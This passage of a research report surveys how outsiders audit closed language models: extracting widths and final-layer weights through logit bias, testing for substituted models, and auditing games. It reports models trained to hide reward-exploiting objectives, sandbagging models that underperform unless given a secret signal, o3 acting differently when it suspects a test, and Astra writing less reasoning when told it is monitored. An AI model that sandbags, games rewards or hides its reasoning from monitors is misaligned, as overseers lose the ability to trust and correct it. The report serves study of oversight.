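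logit(i) − logit(R) = logprob(i) − logprob(R) − B.

They then boosted another four tokens, and so on. At this rate, a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries. But an outsider can find the width from a list that covers only somewhat more tokens than the width itself.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, got OpenAI's permission to measure the widths of five of its models through queries. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost about 200 and 800 dollars, and the team withheld those widths at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, which makes this unusually good evidence about closed models.

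"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also reports recovering the table of weights in the final layer of ada and babbage for under 20 dollars in total, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. For example, doubling all the weights in that layer and halving all the numbers fed into it would leave the logits unchanged, so an auditor can't tell from the logits which of the two versions the developer has.

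Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time and did publish an estimate, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement.

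The guess that the model's width is a power of two is weaker than the measurement behind it. Meta's first Llama models include widths of 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, none of which is a power of two. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the gap between the guess and the measurement, but Finlayson and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI kept the real figures private.

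### What providers changed, and what was lost

Carlini and colleagues treated their discovery as an attack and warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. In March 2025, OpenAI still returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic returned none. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists from an interface without logit bias. The widths above describe models from early 2024 or before, and an auditor probably can't repeat the measurement on a current flagship model.

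Finlayson and colleagues argued for leaving the interfaces unchanged. They pointed out that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy it, and that auditors could benefit from full lists of logits. The space in which a model's logits lie works as a signature. In tests on Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points in training, an output matched only the copy that produced it, not the copies saved just before and after.

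An auditor could have used such signatures to follow a closed model over time. If the logits for a fixed prompt changed but the space stayed the same, the developer had probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained some part of the model other than the final layer. If the space also changed, the developer had probably retrained the whole model. A change in the number of dimensions meant that the model's width had changed, which would have refuted a developer's claim that the new model had the same design as the old one, although an unchanged width would not have confirmed it.

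These inferences depend on the provider not interfering. Carlini and colleagues showed that it easily could, by adding fake dimensions to the final layer with weights too small to affect the answers much. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. The method worked well on companies that weren't trying to defeat it, but a developer with something to hide could have made it measure a false width.

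The few probabilities that interfaces still return can reveal details of the input, but not how many layers the model has. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how much the top logits reveal, including about details unrelated to the user's question. Even with only the top 20, as a real interface might show them, simple classifiers recovered many of these details more often than chance. This gives an auditor without access to activations a weaker way to test whether a model has registered a user's politics.

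### Is this the right model?

An outsider may not need to know a model's design to check whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one (storing its weights with fewer digits).

The obvious check is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues did this, the open models they tested could usually name their family and developer. But when asked for their number of parameters or whether they were quantised, they gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time and otherwise refused or made up a figure. Even the name is easy to fake, since a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other companies' models claim to be Meta's.

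*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a provider's answers come from the same model as a trusted copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the models are the same, an answer from the provider should match the trusted copy's answers about as well as it matches the provider's other answers, and vice versa. If matches between the two sets fall short by more than chance would explain, the provider's system differs from the trusted copy in some way.

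With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, where power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 pairings of company and model, covering nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each pairing cost less than a dollar to test. In eleven of them, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had released. In a few, they differed more than the answers of an entirely different model would have.

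Different answers don't prove that a provider is dishonest, because a bug, a watermark in the text or an unusual setting can also change them. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers, set each model to always pick its most likely token, and found that none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. They also found the test easy to evade. When a provider substituted a quantised model for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

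The newest method, *API-TAIL* (2026) from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is meant to address both problems. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model. An honest provider's unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for any general shift, then counts the answers that still look out of place, as answers from a substitute model should.

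The company tried this on 26 services it had reason to think were honest, and falsely accused each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught a substitution of 10% in at least 69% of audits, using 200 requests. Two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, caught nothing when the company calibrated them against the same range of honest settings. These are a developer's results for its own method. *API-TAIL* missed every substitution of 10%, and caught only 7% of those at 25%, when the substitute was the previous version of Alibaba's Qwen model, served from Alibaba's own platform with ordinary user settings.

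*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed queries may reveal an audit, and the provider can then cheat by sending those queries to the genuine model. Auditors do better with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

### When nobody else has a copy

An auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising an answer is, so this method can't be used on closed models. Comparing sets of answers requires only a trusted source of answers, but for a closed model the only available source is usually the developer.

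Queries alone are enough to check whether resellers provide the models they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that claim to pass on access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to customers in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 models offered by three of them. Eleven of the models failed a check that compared their answers with the fingerprints of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers.

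Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with some other model supports the suspicion that the reseller swapped it in, but doesn't identify the model with certainty. Passing the test also proves little, because the reseller could switch models the following week.

It is harder to check whether OpenAI's own interface serves the model that OpenAI tested and described in its system card, because no outsider has an independent copy to compare it with. Gao and colleagues suggest using the interface's earlier answers as the reference. This can show that the model has changed since March, for example, but not that the March model was the one in the system card. For that, outsiders have only the company's attestation.

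### Guessing size from speed, price and width

People also try to work out how large a closed model is. The number of parameters a model uses per token affects its speed and running cost, so both seem to offer clues.

To write one token, the hardware has to read every parameter in use from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte, and a chip can read three trillion bytes a second. The chip can read the model 30 times a second, so a single conversation can't run faster than 30 tokens a second. If a customer measures 60, the model might use only 50 billion parameters, or the provider might have split 100 billion across two chips or stored each in half a byte. A small helper model might also be drafting the text, with the large one checking several tokens at a time. The customer can't tell from speed alone which explanation is right, and a busy server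 would slow the output and make the model look larger than it is.

Prices are worse evidence of a model's size, because a developer may halve the price after shrinking the model, getting better hardware, or accepting a smaller profit. Carlini and colleagues also mention attempts to infer size from scores on public tests. This only works if models of the same size perform about equally well, but better training methods keep raising the scores a model of a given size can reach.

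Knowing a model's width narrows the range of possible sizes but doesn't reveal the number of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has roughly 12 × width² weights. At a width of 4,096, that is about 200 million per layer, or 6.4 billion for 32 layers and 12.9 billion for 64. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with this width have about seven billion parameters and concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The estimate therefore relies on a guessed width and on the assumption that OpenAI built its model in the usual proportions. Finlayson and colleagues also thought the size might have changed over time, because the cost of running the model had fallen.

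### Which parts of a design outsiders have recovered

| Design fact | What outsiders obtained through the interface |
|---|---|
| Width | Exact figures for five OpenAI models, all confirmed by OpenAI; three published |
| Weights of the final layer | Recovered for ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation |
| Number of parameters | An informed guess for gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Number of layers | Nothing; layers that add zero would leave the answers unchanged |
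| Whether layers run more than once | Nothing; a stack with copied weights gives the same answers |
| Whether the model is a mixture of experts | Nothing |
| How the attention parts work | Nothing |

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond the final layer. That layer only multiplies and adds, so an auditor can use linear algebra to work backwards through it. The earlier layers also apply nonlinear operations, so this method fails there. The two entries about layers are harder still, because the model's answers contain nothing that would reveal them. An auditor who needs those facts has to get them from the developer or get more access than customers have.

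## Experiments that vary the auditor's access

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of closed models generally had little more access than customers did. They could send prompts, read the answers and consult some published documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. By contrast, when Google lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

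Auditors who rely on queries have to guess which prompts are relevant, and they tend to miss rare failures. Queries also test the whole product at once. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, look for their internal causes, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

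Casper and colleagues drew these arguments from a survey of existing work. Their examples are now dated, since the models and attacks all come from January 2024 or earlier. The survey shows which techniques each kind of access allows. To find out how much the extra access helps, researchers have to give auditors with different access the same problem and compare the results.

### Trading access for queries

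Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model simulated auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. At the lowest level of access, the auditors saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added logits or token probabilities, and then the hidden layers (those between input and output) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one fact from the information it receives. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If h is a list of activations, the probe computes the score

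s = w·h + b,

which means multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. Training chooses w and b so that, for example, lies score higher than honest replies. Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks with about 500 to 200,000 parameters as probes, and took the number of parameters as the measure of computing power.

They scored most of these probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

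The probes had three jobs:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions from five numbers, one of which records which of two groups a person belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' average decisions. The probe estimated it from between 4 and 100 queries.
- **Detecting manipulated answers.** Here a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and, for each query, picked a substitute input that was as similar as possible but produced the opposite decision with about the same confidence.
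- **Detecting lies.** The probe read true-or-false answers from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe did not see that instruction.

| Task | More queries | More access to internals | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
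| Manipulated answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps |
| Lies | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | AUROC rises by at most 0.035, given 3,000 transcripts |

Internal access adds little to the fairness audit because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor needs more outputs to estimate it better.

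With manipulation, by contrast, an auditor who sees only a "yes" can't tell whether it belongs to the query without already knowing what the model would say. Detection therefore stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries the probe had. Access to the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard.

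The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest substitute without matching its confidence, the auditor could detect the manipulation from the logit alone almost every time. In both versions, the developer handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. A developer who invented activations to fit the query would be harder to catch, but the experiment didn't test this.

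In detecting lies, having more transcripts nearly made up for having no access to hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Results varied widely between models. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a regulator who set an access requirement after testing Gemma would require too little access for Mistral's model.

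The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included claiming not to know an answer when the user had harmful plans, and choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training transcripts often made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

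An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception has no labelled examples of it, so 0.67 is a better guide to real audits than 0.99. Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise too many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, then among a million replies it would flag 900 lies and about 50,000 honest replies.

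Another method might do better with the same resources, so the figures show the least an auditor could achieve with them, not the most.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The probes were designed to find something specific, but auditors of a new model often don't know what to look for. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret flaw and other teams try to find it.

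In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the scoring system used in training and to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the public interface did not.

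This is only weak evidence for white-box access in particular, although it is often cited in support of it. Only one team had to rely on queries, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The winners also had access to both the model's activations and its training data. The training data may have been what revealed the objective, in which case an auditor would have needed the developer's files more than the activations.

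People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it, which produced 56 models.

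The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| One of three special ways of prompting, with inputs that the agent wrote itself | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
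| Continuing raw text, with inputs from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with inputs from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose first words the auditor supplies, with inputs from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, though they gave the agent more control than an ordinary chat window does. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

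White-box tools helped the agent on some models and hurt it on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training. On those, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

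In one case an internal tool clearly helped. A model expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable components, showed components related to AI governance and criticism of governments. With that information the agent succeeded in 8 runs. However, two of the black-box tools that used a helper model each led to success in 15.

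Some of the white-box failures occurred because the agent didn't make good use of what the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder found a component for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed it up, and Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may get better at using what the tools reveal as they improve. So the benchmark measures what a modest AI agent gains from each tool in 2026 better than it measures how much information the activations contain.

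### Deciding whether a model is holding back

Human auditors did get to use activations in an experiment on sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, split into a red team that prepared five language models and a blue team that had to judge them. Two models underperformed on certain tests unless they received a secret signal, which let the red team prove they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to make them look suspicious.

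The blue team had the weights and 160 hours of working time, but at first could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

Black-box methods led to most of the blue team's errors. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes, and nobody found anything suspicious in its transcripts. The blue team also tried different prompts, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump when a prompt got it to stop underperforming. But honest models improved as much or more, sometimes after a prompt that had nothing to do with the task. In an earlier practice round with cruder sandbaggers, the team had caught one of the two by reading transcripts and had accused no honest model. Black-box methods can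 therefore work when a model hides its ability poorly.

The blue team had trained linear probes to distinguish a model's activations when it plays an honest character from those when it plays a dishonest one. Cedar scored high across many tests, more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the team couldn't show that the probes measured deception rather than something else, so it gave them little weight. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, the other sandbagger.

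The researchers then gave the blue team 80 more hours and allowed it to fine-tune the models. The team had time to train four of the five models, each time on a single correct worked answer, and measured how far the model's score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team now classified two of the five correctly. It ran out of time to try this training on the one kind of test where Oak underperformed. A check after the game showed that the training would have raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. The method also produced false alarms. An honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect that model.

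Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full ability on the task it came from. A regulator who needs to know how dangerous a model could be can measure it after such training, without deciding whether it was sandbagging before. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. They also had only one blue team and ten models across both rounds, too few to estimate how often any method works.

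### The argument for white-box access in 2026

Test results are a poor sample of a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy post produced with the auditing organisation AVERI, gives this as the main reason evaluators need to see inside models. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception before release, wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer's own testers can alter a model's activations to make it less likely to recognise a test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same.

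The best evidence in the post comes from a project with OpenAI on its model o3. When researchers deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This shows that the model's belief that it might be in a test itself changes its behaviour. The experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning text. Standard black-box access doesn't include that ability, but a developer could offer it without revealing any activations.

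On access to activations, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of its own model, Mythos Preview. Tools that read the model's activations found signs that it recognised a test without writing so in 6.5% of cases, while it did write so in 0.8%. If the tools are right, an auditor who reads only the chain of thought would miss most cases in which the model recognised a test. The tools' accuracy is hard to check because the model wrote nothing about recognising the test that could be compared with the readings.

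Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since better access would make its own work easier, and the post draws on an unpublished working paper. The post is also not fully independent of the 2024 argument, because three of that paper's authors worked at Apollo. More importantly, none of its figures measures whether outside auditors reach the right conclusion more often when they have activations. Sheshadri and colleagues did measure this for an AI agent, which reached the right conclusion more often with black-box tools.

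Still, the benchmark doesn't refute Apollo. Most of the benchmark's hidden behaviours appear in ordinary conversation if someone asks the right question, whereas Apollo worries about models that behave well whenever they recognise a test. Cedar is closer to that concern because it underperformed in the tests meant to measure it. Querying Cedar misled the auditors, and its activations suggested the correct conclusion, but it was fine-tuning that changed their minds.

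Steering a model's activations can mislead an auditor. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Reducing a model's awareness of tests is a different intervention, but an outside evaluator given a tool for this would need time to find out whether it reveals the model's usual behaviour or creates new behaviour.

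### What happens when the design is unknown

None of these studies of access, hidden behaviours and sandbagging gave auditors a model's internals while withholding its architecture. Goyal and colleagues used their own small classifiers and four open language models. Sheshadri and colleagues altered Llama and, for a further set of models, Alibaba's Qwen. Taylor and colleagues started from public models by Meta and Mistral. The language models were all transformers of well-known design, and the studies' tools depended on that in several ways.

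The lie-detecting probes read the hidden state 97% of the way through each network. An auditor can locate that point only by knowing how many layers the network has and that each one runs once. Suppose a closed model runs a block of 16 layers twice, so that each layer produces two lists of activations for every token. If the developer's interface returned only the second list, the auditor would receive 16 sets of activations and could not tell from them that half the block's computation was missing.

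Some tools also have to be made for a particular model. AuditBench used sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B and released publicly. Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the list of numbers from a middle layer, to see which word the model would predict at that point. This is reasonable for a standard transformer because its layers all add to the same list. If a new design rewrote the list between layers, the lens might still produce words, but meaningless ones.

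The probe that detected manipulated answers also had the advantage of training on about 1,050 classifiers with exactly the same layers as those it was later tested on, so it could learn what activations normally look like for a given input. Outside auditors can't train a probe this way for a closed model, because nobody outside the developer has a thousand models with the same layers.

Yew, one of the honest models in the sandbagging game, was the closest any of these experiments came to a disguised architecture. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was. The blue team had the weights, but the rules barred it from working out which original any model came from. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. It had expected the models to be more capable than its reference model, also Llama 3.1 8B, and became suspicious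 when Yew was not. An auditor with a false idea of what a model is can therefore mistake honest performance for sandbagging.

One game with one padded model can't show how often this would happen or how much a description of the design would have helped. The black-box results should apply to unfamiliar designs more easily, because an agent that only chats with a model doesn't use its layers. So should the results from training on a single worked answer, which an auditor could do through a fine-tuning service without knowing the architecture. An unfamiliar design could hurt methods that read activations the most, and these experiments don't establish how well those methods would work on one.

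## GPT-6 Astra and the measurement of an undisclosed architecture

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information claimed in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make Astra, and models like it, reveal less of their thinking. According to the article, the technique was recurrent depth, also called looping, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token.

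The report alarmed safety researchers because developers rely on the chain of thought to catch AI agents doing things nobody authorised. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes several of them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

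### What OpenAI confirmed

A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps a model's operations and how their results feed into one another, and its depth is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Pachocki also called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three other OpenAI researchers soon made similar statements, according to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, written the day after the report.

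Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops, which his statement doesn't mention. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would amount to a confirmation, but the essay's source for that detail is The Information's article. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but still calls it a rumour. He notes that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

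OpenAI did confirm in Astra's system card that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from a test of controllability, which is how well a model can alter its own chain of thought when told to. Low scores are good for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily censor it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that almost every reasoning model failed the test when OpenAI first published such a score in March 2026. By September, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

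When testers told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only commands to tools. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is less reassuring if OpenAI's checks needed the chain of thought to spot misbehaviour.

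| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information, from inside sources; OpenAI's chief scientist did not address it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI's chief scientist; no outside check |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's system card |
| It runs three or four loops | A guess in the essay, based on the factor of two |
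| Looping made it harder to monitor | The Information's claim; no public experiment supports or refutes it |

### How recurrent depth works

Raschka explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It has 22 layers, each with its own weights. A token's list of numbers passes through layers 1 to 22, as in any transformer. The model then feeds the result back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again before computing logits and picking the next token. Each token therefore gets 44 layers of processing, though the model stores weights for only 22.

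Reusing the same layers for a second pass saves memory for weights but not computation, since the second pass takes as much as the first. The attention layers also store intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these differ between passes, so the model must keep two sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set and got a worse model. They also tried a third pass, which helped only a little and slowed training.

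Other designs let the number of loops vary. The Information compared Astra's technique to one that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their model has two ordinary layers, then a block of four layers that loops, then two more ordinary layers. If e is the output of the first two layers and s(k) is the state after k loops, then

s(k) = F(P[s(k−1), e]),

where P is a learned step that merges the two lists and F is the block of four layers. Including e every time gives the block a fresh look at the input. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can later choose 8, 32 or 64. At 64 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers, although the model stores only eight. On a test of common sense, the benefit mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming gained from more.

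In these designs, the model does its looping before it produces each token, so it can still write a chain of thought one token at a time like any other model. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore not true of them. Looping allows more computation before each token, so the model might need fewer tokens.

### Why outsiders couldn't identify the cause

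Astra probably differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its training data, its training methods and perhaps its size, as well as any loops. Raschka argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so its reasoning gets shorter with or without loops. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for using fewer. He interprets the system card as showing that short traces account for most of Astra's decline in monitorability.

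Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also says the cause is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture contributing significantly. This is a weak claim because the same evidence is consistent with Raschka's explanation.

The closest experimental evidence involves a different kind of recurrence. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), as Raschka describes it, researchers fed each token's final hidden state into the processing of the next token. A one-billion-parameter model then wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

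To find out whether looping affects how well monitors can read Astra, someone would have to train two models on the same data with the same methods, one looped and one not, and compare them. Only OpenAI has Astra's training data and methods. Outsiders can't even tell from Astra's answers whether it loops, because a looped model and an unlooped one whose layers repeat the same weights produce identical logits.

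In November 2026 OpenAI studied how its models had changed from GPT-5 to Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the study linked the decline in transparency to architectural decisions as well as to growing capability, training methods and efforts to cut computing costs. If that summary is accurate, it fits poorly with Pachocki's "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Both could still be true if the study counts ordinary changes, such as a larger model, as architectural decisions. The article doesn't report how much each factor contributed.

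### Counting the steps between readable words

A looped model has no more room for unreadable reasoning than an ordinary model of the same total depth, so it makes sense to measure how many steps a model takes between tokens rather than ask whether it loops. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a way to do this in March, six months before the dispute over Astra.

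The three Google DeepMind researchers break a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so they count as one step. The researchers then mark the points where information passes through something a person can read, such as a written token. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps that avoids those points. The same function can have many circuits (arrangements of simple operations), so the definition takes the shallowest:

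Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

The circuit also has to be of reasonable size, because a gigantic lookup table could otherwise stand in for a deep computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, which takes one step. It then adds the results in two steps, first as two pairs and then the two sums, and applies the function in one more. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the whole network takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. In general, adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

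The researchers calculated depths for Google's open Gemma 3 models ranging from 4,490 for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large model is probably intractable.

In September, Redwood Research published a variant called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, which specifies more exactly which tokens count as readable. The model must have learned to produce them from human material such as text, code or images. The developer must not have added new symbols or raw vectors to the output, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during ordinary training. This rule lets a company calculate the depth from the design and training plan before training begins.

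Redwood also counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, which makes its circuits shallower. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 by the Google DeepMind count but 1,954 by Redwood's. A depth reported without a method is therefore ambiguous by more than a factor of two, and Pachocki didn't explain his method. His ratio of Astra's depth to GPT-4's is safer than a raw number, provided he counted both models in the same way. Redwood recommends stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. But GPT-4's design is also secret, so outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth from his ratio.

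### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, h the hidden size (the model's width) and S the context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account.

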